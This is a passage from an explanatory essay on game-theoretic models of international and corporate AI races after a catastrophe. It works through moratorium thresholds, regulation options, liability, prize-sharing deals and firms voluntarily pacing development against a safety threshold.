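With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, equal states have thresholds of 1.59 and 8.86. At the first, a lone racer's expected gain equals its expected loss. Racing alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, so about 39% of its wins come from cutting corners. But 15% of all its wins end in catastrophe, in which it loses the prize and also suffers C. The gain and loss are equal when 0.15 × (1 + C) is about 0.39.

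The second threshold is much higher because racing back adds little danger. A state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18% of the time, and a risky system arrives anyway in the other 82%. Racing back adds danger only in the 18% of cases where the state would have won safely, and it raises the state's chance of winning to 50%. A state will give up that gain only if it regards a catastrophe as almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

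| One state's payoff | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is below 1.59, both states race. Between 1.59 and 8.86, either joint pausing or joint racing is stable, and above 8.86 both pause. A catastrophe that raised C from 1 to 3 would make a moratorium between equals possible, though not certain. At C = 3, a state does better by pausing if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause too. The required chance is 79% at C = 2 and 20% at C = 5.

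These values of C imply that states would tolerate a surprising amount of danger. When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a state with C = 1 would accept up to a 50% chance of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat. At C = 3 it would accept up to 25%, and at C = 8.86 about 10%.

The result also requires both states to learn the same lesson from the catastrophe. If it moved one of two equal states to C = 3 and left the other at C = 1, the second would race regardless, and the first would race in response. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work.

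### A leader and a laggard

With Δ = 0.2, the two states no longer have the same thresholds.

| The state pauses if C is at least | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its rival pauses | 1.59 | 0 | 3.56 |
| When its rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

(The formula gives −0.38 for the leader's first threshold, so the leader answers a pause with a pause even if a catastrophe would cost it nothing beyond the lost prize.)

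Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic worlds, which differ in what is stable:

- In Preemption, both states race. With this gap, that happens below C = 1.35.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This is the outcome between 1.35 and 3.56.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause, which is the only stable outcome above 3.56.
- In Trust, both can pause or both can race. It covers the whole range from 1.59 to 8.86 for equal states but does not occur at all when Δ is 0.2.

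Raising C from 1 to 3 therefore moves unequal rivals from Preemption to Subversion, but a moratorium between them remains unstable. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did. The laggard would then get 0.15 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it would race. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 15% to about 6%, because the leader would win 62% of the time with a safe system.

A somewhat worse catastrophe would instead favor a moratorium between unequal states. At C = 4, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would do best by pausing too, so neither would need to trust the other. Equal states would need to trust each other until C reached 8.86. A clear gap between rivals therefore makes a moratorium harder to start but easier to rely on once fear is high enough.

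The laggard also gains little from racing at C = 3 (0.03), while its racing lowers the leader's payoff by 0.43, so both could benefit from a bargain. If the leader could credibly promise the laggard an eighth of the value of winning, W would fall from 1 to 0.875 and the laggard would pause. But the leader would have to keep the promise after winning, and nothing in the model guarantees that it would.

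One rival might also value winning more than the other. A commenter on the essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven objected that China isn't really racing to superintelligence and cares more about spreading cheap models through its industry. Suppose two states were equally capable, but W was 1 for one and 0.3 for the other. At C = 1 both would still race, because the less ambitious state would race if its rival did. At C = 3 the less ambitious state would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would then pause too. If the commenter is right, a catastrophe could do more to bring about a pause than the calculation for equal rivals suggests.

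Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played rival companies in pairs. In each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately. The player who had gone furthest by the end won a prize, but winners and players who tied could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with their share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

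Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, as the laggard does in Subversion. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which is how players would behave in a trust game. However, both findings come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, and the one about race position was statistically significant only when they controlled for each player's first move.

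Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development. This counts against the idea that greater danger produces restraint. Theory had also predicted a change. In Fernández Domingos and Han's simplified version of the game, starting unsafe is an equilibrium strategy at 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the opponent. However, the risk in the experiment was private, since a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, whereas the case for a moratorium depends on a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

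### If racing itself looks more dangerous

The catastrophe could change how likely the next one seems, as well as how bad it would be. Suppose equal states come to believe that racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, while cutting corners still brings the same speed. The threshold above which a moratorium is possible then falls from 1.59 to about 0.29, so one becomes possible even at C = 1. The threshold above which both states pause without needing to trust each other falls from 8.86 to about 3.06.

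The result is different in the model as written, because one parameter sets both risk and speed. Lowering s from 0.85 to 0.70 doubles the danger and also doubles B, the speed advantage. The thresholds become 0.58 and 21.3. A state that paused alone would win only 5% of the time, so it would have to fear catastrophe enormously to let its rival race ahead.

The original formula fits a state that decides to take twice as many shortcuts. But a disaster that showed that the usual shortcuts were more dangerous than anyone had thought would not make them any faster, so the first calculation better fits the aftermath of a catastrophe.

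The perceived risk may matter more than C. A government with C = 20 considers extinction 20 times as bad as winning is good. At a 15% risk, its C would be far above the highest threshold for equal states, and it should already have stopped on its own. If such governments are racing anyway, one explanation is that they think the risk is much lower. At a perceived risk of 1%, with the speed advantage unchanged, the thresholds for equal states are about 38 and 171, so this government would race. A catastrophe that persuaded it and its rival that the risk was 15% would make both pause, even if neither changed its view of how bad extinction would be.

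Uncertainty about the contest (σ) also has a large effect. If σ doubles to 0.2 and the risk stays at 15%, the thresholds for equal states drop to 0.76 and 2.16. At C = 3 they would both pause, and so would unequal states with Δ = 0.2. Whether a moratorium between unequal rivals is stable after C has risen to 3 therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues explain σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in the formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ affects only who builds it.

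### A moratorium in which somebody still wins

When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins the race and collects the prize, with no risk of catastrophe. Pausing is therefore more like developing AI with the greatest possible care than halting development, as a ban would. The baseline path in RAND's model has the same feature, since one country is certain to build AGI whatever the two choose.

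A real halt has different payoffs. Suppose two equal states both stop, and each values the present situation at 0.5, halfway between a safe defeat and a safe win. A state that cheats then has no competitor and is certain to win, so its payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. The ban is stable if this payoff is less than 0.5, which requires C to exceed 2.33. A catastrophe that raised C from 1 to 3 would still make a ban possible.

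But no value of C would make a state keep to the ban while its rival raced. A state that has halted cannot win, and its restraint doesn't prevent the risky system from arriving. If it joined the race, the risk would remain 15% and it would win half the time. Safe Harmony disappears, leaving at most a trust game, as in RAND's model, however high the fear. Roussel and colleagues' strongest result, that enough fear makes trust unnecessary, therefore applies to careful development but not to a ban. Safe Harmony could return if a second racer added to the risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, because it ends as soon as one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build a system too.

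A real halt would also appeal to different states. With Δ = 0.2, a laggard has only a 12% chance of winning a careful race, so it would much rather keep the present situation, if that is worth 0.5 to it. At C = 3 it would get 0.40 by cheating and would therefore stick to the ban. The leader has the opposite preference, because a careful race gives it an 88% chance of winning. Two frightened states could agree that racing has to stop and still disagree about whether to replace it with a ban or with careful development. (Roussel and colleagues also expect that a third choice, carrying on with more safety than a racer, would be rational under narrow conditions.)

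The model is also played only once, whereas a real state that pauses can watch its rival and change its mind. Repeated play could help a moratorium. At C = 1, a state evenly matched with its rival gains only 0.07 by breaking a joint pause, and the prospect of the rival racing in later rounds could outweigh that gain, unless the breach won the race immediately. But a leader that pauses alone uses up its lead, so repeated play could also hurt a moratorium.

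*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models development over time, with a follower that starts six months behind and overtakes a paused leader after about 12 months. If development at full speed would take 18 months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 29% when the leader pauses alone at the best moment and 6.7% when both sides pause for 24 months. If it would take 36 months, the figures are 49% and 26.1%. These levels depend on the hazards the model assumes, but the comparison counts against Subversion. A leader's lone pause, which looks fairly safe in a single-move game, protects the world much less than a joint one.

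### Evidence that governments fear loss of control

Roussel and colleagues say that perceptions of C are rising, so a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than commonly assumed. Most of their evidence comes from 2023. In a YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Later polling by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. Governments also acted on AI risks. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park the following month. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of safety institutes.

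This is weak evidence about C. The polls measured whether people were worried, while C is how bad a government thinks loss of control would be compared with how good winning would be. A worried voter may think loss of control is likely but not especially bad, or may fear a rival's victory even more. The three polls used different questions, so they can't show a trend, and they provide almost no evidence about opinion in China, whose C matters just as much in the model.

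Governments' actions are better evidence than poll responses, but signing declarations and founding safety institutes is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Other actions suggest that the race will continue. Roussel and colleagues themselves report that, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against it by citing Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a path to superintelligence. The White House plan of July 2025, which Abraham and colleagues cite as an example of competitive pressure, is titled *Winning the Race*. In an essay for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel's group concedes that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk, and that the model doesn't predict a pause.

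## The case for regulation between a ban and free development

After a catastrophe, a government could let AI development continue under binding limits. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues leaves out this option. Including it gives a state a better choice when it doesn't trust its rival, but also gives each state a new way to break a pause.

### A third option in the moratorium model

The following figures extend the model and are not Roussel and colleagues' own results. Two equally capable states can each pause, regulate or race. A state that regulates has a safety level s of 0.95, so its system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The other values are the same as before: s is 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. State i beats state j with probability

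1/(1 + e^(−(sⱼ − sᵢ)/σ)).

A state that regulates therefore beats a pausing rival 62% of the time and a racing rival 27% of the time. When the loss from a catastrophe is C = 3, one state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival regulates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | 0.284 | −0.185 |
| **State regulates** | 0.498 | 0.325 | −0.114 |
| **State races** | 0.327 | 0.252 | −0.025 |

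At this value of C, a state's best response is to copy whatever its rival does, so a joint pause, joint regulation and joint racing are all stable. This changes at other values of C.

| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 2.00 | Joint racing |
| 2.00 to 2.93 | Joint racing or joint regulation |
| 2.93 to 5.16 | Joint racing, joint regulation or a joint pause |
| 5.16 to 6.30 | Joint racing or a joint pause |
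| Above 6.30 | A joint pause |

When the states could only pause or race, a joint pause was stable from C = 1.59. Adding the option to regulate raises that threshold to 2.93, because modest shortcuts add speed at little risk. If its rival pauses, a state that races adds 1.59 percentage points to its chance of a safe win for each point of catastrophe risk. A state that regulates raises that chance from 50% to 59.1% and creates only a 3.1% risk of catastrophe, a gain of 2.93 points for each point of risk.

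A catastrophe that raised C from 1 to 2.5 would therefore make joint regulation possible but not a joint pause. If the states tried to pause, one would switch to regulation, the other would follow, and each would get a payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.5. If regulation were 99% safe instead of 95%, switching to it would be even more tempting, and a joint pause would need C to be at least 3.76.

The problem is worse for a real ban, under which nobody builds anything. Suppose again that each state values the present situation at 0.5. A state that broke the ban by developing under regulation would have no competitor, so its expected payoff would be 0.95 − 0.05C. It would therefore prefer to keep the ban only if C exceeded 9, whereas a C of 2.33 was enough to deter a state whose only alternative to the ban was racing.

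Regulation is a good hedge for a state that doesn't know what its rival will do. At C = 3, a state that is sure its rival will either pause or race does best by regulating whenever it puts the chance of a pause between 34% and 97%. Few governments would be 97% sure that a rival would pause in the months after a catastrophe.

Regulation can also help to end a race. If states can only race or pause, a state facing a racing rival keeps racing until C reaches 8.86. When regulation is also an option, the state switches to it once C reaches 6.30. Its rival's best response is then to pause, so the race can end without either state having to trust the other.

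As before, the ranges depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.2, joint regulation is stable only between about 0.87 and 1.70, and both states still pause at C = 3.

### Adopting a technology while learning whether it is dangerous

The calculation treats the 5% risk as known, but the survivors of a catastrophe might have little idea how dangerous further development would be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study how quickly a society facing such uncertainty should adopt a new technology. Their model has a single decision-maker, the planner, who cares about the whole economy and has no foreign rival.

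Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and the planner initially assigns this a probability of μ. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year. The disaster causes damage in every sector that uses the new technology, and each of those sectors has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

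Every quiet year makes the planner more optimistic. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Let Q_O and Q_N be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N their growth rates, ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and δ the sector's damage as a multiple of its output. The planner switches a sector to the new technology when

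Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

This version omits a term for how well the technology suits each sector. The left side is the extra output now. On the right, μλη is the chance per year of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, and the square brackets contain everything the sector would then lose. μ falls as years pass without a disaster, so the planner starts with the sectors that would lose least and adds others over time.

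In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2%, the discount rate is 4%, η is one half and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. By their formulas, the planner would have switched 3% of sectors to the new technology after 20 years and 29% after 30.

If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The planner adopts a more capable technology more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. And when the benefits are growing almost as fast as the planner discounts them, a short delay sacrifices little of their value.

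This argument is about what to do before a disaster. After one, the planner knows that the technology is dangerous. In the main version of the model, the damage outweighs the benefits in every sector, so the planner in effect bans the technology, except in sectors that can't return to the old one.

A more general version supports rules that differ by sector, even after a disaster. A sector keeps the new technology if its output minus the damage is still more than the old technology would produce. If the new technology produces twice as much as the old one, a sector whose damage equals 40% of its output would keep it, because it would still have 1.2 times the old output. A sector whose damage equals 60% would give it up, because it would have only 0.8 times the old output.

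Gradual adoption would also make sense again if the survivors faced a new unknown, such as a later generation of AI. If they thought it had a 50% chance of leading to another disaster, they would need about 28 years without one to lower that estimate to 20% when λ is 5%. If λ were 0.5%, they would need about 280 years, because each year without a disaster would be much weaker evidence of safety. So the model supports patient regulation only if years without a disaster are informative, which the essay on unprecedented catastrophes denied.

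Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they count only the damage they bear themselves. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm's private damage is the square root of the social damage, so when the damage to society is four times a sector's output, the damage to the firm is only twice that output. After 30 years, firms would have adopted the technology in about 92% of sectors, whereas the planner would have adopted it in 29%.

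A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N),

where γ is the firm's own damage as a multiple of output. For the firm with γ = 2 and δ = 4, the tax starts at about 71% of output and falls to about 19% after 30 quiet years. But the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors works only if firms with higher private damage also do more social damage. It fails for something like disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms.

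In such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which lets less dangerous sectors choose whether to use the technology and bars the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone, provided private damage is below social damage in every sector.

### Why rivals end up with the same restrictions

Rival powers each decide for themselves how tightly to restrict their own developers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows why their restrictions would converge to a level set by the most reckless player.

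Each of N players chooses how much freedom, x, to give its technology. A catastrophe hits everyone if the largest x passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, the players compete, and player i wins with probability xᵢ^α/(x₁^α + … + x_N^α). The exponent α measures how decisive a technological edge is. Each player's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it loses without one, and v if it wins, where v can differ between players.

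A player that is stricter than the others lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the loosest player sets the risk. It therefore relaxes its rules until they match the loosest player's. The player with the highest v has the most to gain from going further, so a common level of restriction lasts only if that player is content with it.

When risk rises in proportion to x, the chance of catastrophe at the strictest stable level is

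p = 1/[1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + v/N)/(αv)],

where v belongs to the most reckless player. With v = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives the following chances.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

These are the best cases, since having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium too.

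In Polborn's model, the danger is greatest with two rivals. This conflicts with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which five teams took more risk than two. With more rivals in Polborn's model, a player who loosens the rules slightly is less likely to win by doing so, but a catastrophe would be just as bad for them. However, he holds v constant for the most reckless player and requires it to be at most 1. In reality, each extra competitor might be more reckless than all the others.

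Polborn's model suggests that the response to a catastrophe could be disappointing. If two players start with v = 0.1 and the catastrophe lowers it to 0.01 for only one of them, the restrictions don't change. If it lowers v to 0.05 for both, the chance of another catastrophe falls from 42% to 27% when α is 30. If the players instead learn that each increase in freedom is twice as dangerous as they had thought, they halve the freedom they allow, but the chance of another catastrophe is still 42%, the same as they had believed before the first one.

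The same model strongly supports rules that bind everyone. At a 42% chance of catastrophe, each of the two players expects a payoff of about −0.39. If an outside authority held both to a completely safe level, each would expect 0.05 and still win half the time, so both would prefer the rule. Neither can create it alone.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Governments can regulate companies in their own countries, but a rule may fail if it applies to the wrong one. For many AI products, a general developer builds the underlying model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as healthcare. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game in which a government sets a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The general developer invests first, the specialist adds to its work, and they share the revenue.

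In the basic example, the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires a level of 0.4 from the specialist alone. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though it already exceeded the requirement. The general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless, so it adds nothing, saves its costs and collects half the revenue. Its payoff from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's drops from 0.1875 to 0.04.

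In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by keeping its investment unchanged. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule reduces safety whenever costs are quadratic and the two companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule for the general developer alone never has this effect.

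A better rule covers both companies. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises to 0.25. Without the rule, each company wants the other to invest more in safety but can't hold it to a promise to do so. Regulation is easier to defend politically than a ban because the companies can gain from it.

A catastrophe could easily lead a government to make the weaker kind of rule. If an AI system caused a disaster at a power company, the obvious target for regulation would be the company that had used it, and a quick compromise might set a standard that most companies using AI already met. In the model, AI developers would respond by doing less to make their systems safe. Real developers may also worry about their reputation, which the model leaves out.

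### When regulating a race costs more than it saves

Regulation can also prevent progress that was worth the risk. Han and co-authors study this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have earned high payoffs rather than work out their best responses. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams lose some payoff to precautions and advance at speed 1, while unsafe teams avoid that loss and advance faster. The teams that finish first share a prize. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) explains that the chance of a disaster rises with the number of times the winners have skipped safety measures.

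A stripped-down version with two teams shows when a rule helps. Suppose unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the prize is worth 1, the cost of safety is negligible, and a disaster wipes out the winner's prize. Each number below is a team's expected prize per unit of time. (A safe team racing against an unsafe one gets nothing.)

| Chance of disaster if the winner is unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe |
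|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

At 20%, the teams are better off when both are unsafe, so a rule forcing them to be safe would do more harm than good. At 50%, they would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by cutting corners, so a rule helps. At 90%, safe teams do better on average than unsafe ones in an evenly mixed population, so safety can spread without a rule. The boundaries between these cases are at 33% and 78%.

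The full models have the same structure. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) maps how common unsafe behaviour becomes at different speeds and levels of risk, and finds conditions in which safe behaviour is preferable but does not prevail. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it under those conditions but suppresses beneficial innovation under others. Punishing only teams that break a voluntary safety commitment avoids most of this damage, presumably because teams with good reason to move fast don't make the commitment.

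In these models, a survived catastrophe would matter because it would change the estimated risk. If developers and governments raised their estimate from 20% to 50%, a rule that had been wasteful would become useful. If they raised it to 90%, developers might restrain themselves.

However, the simplified version assumes that only the winner suffers from a disaster, which makes fast development look better than it would if everyone suffered. If each team also lost an amount equal to the whole prize in a disaster at the 20% level, two unsafe teams would expect 0.3 each, less than the 0.5 they would get by being safe. The warning about over-regulation is therefore more convincing for ordinary accidents than for global ones.

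### Making the developer pay

A government can also leave the decision to the developer and change what a failure costs it. In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, the size of a disaster didn't affect the race because it hurt the leader and the follower equally. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, he proposes an additional liability, D_private, that only the leader would pay. The value of AGI above which each player would rather lead than follow then becomes

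V_P = [I + (1 − π)D_private]/[(1 − 2S)π].

As before, deploying costs I = 1, the system is aligned with probability π = 0.8, and the follower's share S is 0. When D is 20, the threshold is 1.25 without liability. A liability of 20 raises it to 6.25, which rules out deployments on which the leader would expect a loss even before paying the penalty. A liability of 40 raises it to 11.25, the level at which the two players together would break even. Tan calls a liability of 2D the double liability rule, because it makes the leader account for the harm to both players.

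Damages could not be collected after a terminal disaster, because there would be no court to award them and nobody to receive them. Tan therefore wants developers to hand over the money in advance, either by putting it in an account controlled by an independent custodian or by issuing catastrophe bonds, whose proceeds a separate legal entity would hold. A developer would forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed.

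His formula doesn't quite fit that proposal, because it multiplies the liability by 1 − π, as if the developer paid only when its system was misaligned. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 8 would have the same effect as a liability of 40 when 1 − π is 0.2, because 0.2 × 40 = 8. The deposit could therefore be much smaller than 2D, but the certificate would then have to be a reliable sign of safety.

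Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and considers liability most useful for severe but survivable disasters. A smaller liability would still raise the threshold, but a developer that expected to dominate the world after winning might accept losing the deposit. Liability also requires an authority that can take the money, so it suits firms better than rival states.

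### Sharing the prize or the technology

Another way to slow the race is to make losing less painful. If the leader had to give the follower a share S of the value of a successful AGI, each player would have less reason to deploy first. In Tan's model, the share needed to raise the threshold to the level that is best for both players is

S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

This share is 4/9, or about 44%, when D is 20 and about 49% when D is 100. A 25% share raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5, and a 40% share only to 6.25. The survivors of a catastrophe would therefore have to agree to split the prize almost equally, and the more they feared another disaster, the more equal the split would have to be.

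Tan suggests a treaty based on the windfall clause, a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues for distributing the profits of advanced AI. As with the bargain between a leader and a laggard in the moratorium model, nothing guarantees that the leader would pay once it had won.

Sharing technology along the way could make such a promise more credible. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager that the Centre for the Governance of AI released in 2022, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive this help in return for not acquiring them.

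The deal can enforce itself because shared discoveries let the laggard keep up and resume the race if it needs to, so the leader always has a reason to keep to it. If the leader only paid the laggard to stay out, the laggard would fall further behind until it was no longer a threat, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse such a deal.

When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little to fear from a race. A catastrophe could make a leader more willing to share, because it would have more reason to stop others from running dangerous experiments. But if the catastrophe set the leader back, the gap might become too small for the laggard to accept the deal. The states would also have to separate discoveries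 that are safe to share from those that bring the laggard closer to the forbidden technology. This may be harder for general-purpose AI than for nuclear power.

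## When rival firms slow down without being made to

After a catastrophe, AI companies would have to decide how fast to develop AI before governments had agreed on any rule. Even without a rule, they might slow down because another disaster could destroy the profits they hope to earn. Fudenberg and Koh work out when that fear is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. Their model dates from September 2026, the same month that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

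### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development, so it never falls. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

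While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which may grow with the distance between the frontier and the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Racing makes a firm's own profits grow at the rate α and reduces the growth of its rival's by β. If both race, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at the rate r.

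Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands:

- A firm that is level with its rival races up to the threshold and then moves along with it at speed g. If both firms are slightly above the threshold, they stop until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is behind races until it has caught up.
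- A firm that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment to stop racing and let its rival draw level. If its lead is valuable enough, that moment never comes.

A leader that slows down therefore gives up its lead. The firms also see each other's progress immediately, and slowing down would be harder to sustain if that progress were hidden.

### Why there are three regimes

Suppose the hazard is λ everywhere above the threshold, and both firms are at the threshold. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Both firms do at least as well by pacing together when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

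Below that boundary, no threat can keep the firms pacing for ever. A firm that races alone faces the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much, so it can guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing, whatever its rival does.

A higher boundary, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing is an equilibrium. Suppose a leader is on the threshold and its rival will race regardless. Until the rival catches up, the leader alone sets the frontier, so it can keep both firms safe by pacing. It gives up growth of (1 − g)α by doing so, which is more than it would give up if both firms paced, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. The leader races if λ is below (1 − g)α and does better by pacing, at least for a while, if λ is above it.

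This matters even when the firms are level. A level firm can't reduce the risk by slowing down if its rival keeps racing, because the rival then sets the frontier. But when λ is above the higher boundary, a rival left alone in front would want to slow down. So a firm can stop and rely on its rival to slow down too, for fear of losing everything. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because an equilibrium in this model requires a best response from every position, including those the firms would reach only if one of them changed course.

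The following calculations apply these formulas to made-up values and are not Fudenberg and Koh's own results. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

If safety advances at g = 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Faster safety work can therefore increase voluntary restraint as much as greater fear can.

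When the hazard rises with distance, faster safety work also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety work still favours pacing on balance. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

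### Why one firm cannot always start a slowdown

Between the two boundaries, firms are in a situation much like a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with r = 3 and a risk that rises with distance. The effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, is 0.9. A leader on the threshold has a lead of 0.1. If it paces until its rival catches up, and both then race, it gets 0.3396 times its current rate of profit. It would have got 0.3448 times that rate by racing from the start, so the short period of safety is worth less to the leader than what it gives up by slowing down.

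The same slowdown would be worth about 0.370 if the rival began pacing once it had caught up. The leader's first move is the same in both cases, and whether it is worthwhile depends only on what the leader expects to happen afterwards. A company that slows down after a catastrophe and is overtaken by its rival may have misjudged which equilibrium the two were in.

The size of the lead matters too. With a constant hazard of 0.7, a leader on the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is less than about 0.10. With a hazard of 0.9, the lead must be less than about 0.29, and above 1 a lead of any size will do. A moderately frightening catastrophe could therefore restrain two closely matched companies but not a dominant one.

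More elaborate strategies make other outcomes possible. Sufficiently patient firms can do better than permanent pacing by taking turns, so that one develops while the other holds back. The firms accept some risk during each turn, but they gain more from the extra growth. Voluntary cooperation between profit-seeking firms may therefore be less cautious than pacing. (At a hazard below the lower boundary, racing is the only possible outcome from a tie on the threshold if the firms are impatient enough, which in the example means that r + λ exceeds 5.)

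### When a survived disaster raises the estimated hazard

The firms in this model know the hazard from the start, so they never learn anything about risk, and no disaster is survivable. The simplest way to represent a survived catastrophe is to raise both firms' estimate of the hazard after it happens and restart the game.

Suppose the firms believed, before the catastrophe, that the hazard was 0.4. If r = 3, g = 0.5 and the firms start level on the threshold, they expect these payoffs, as multiples of their current rate of profit.

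| Estimated hazard | Both race | Both pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Both are equilibria |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing is an equilibrium |

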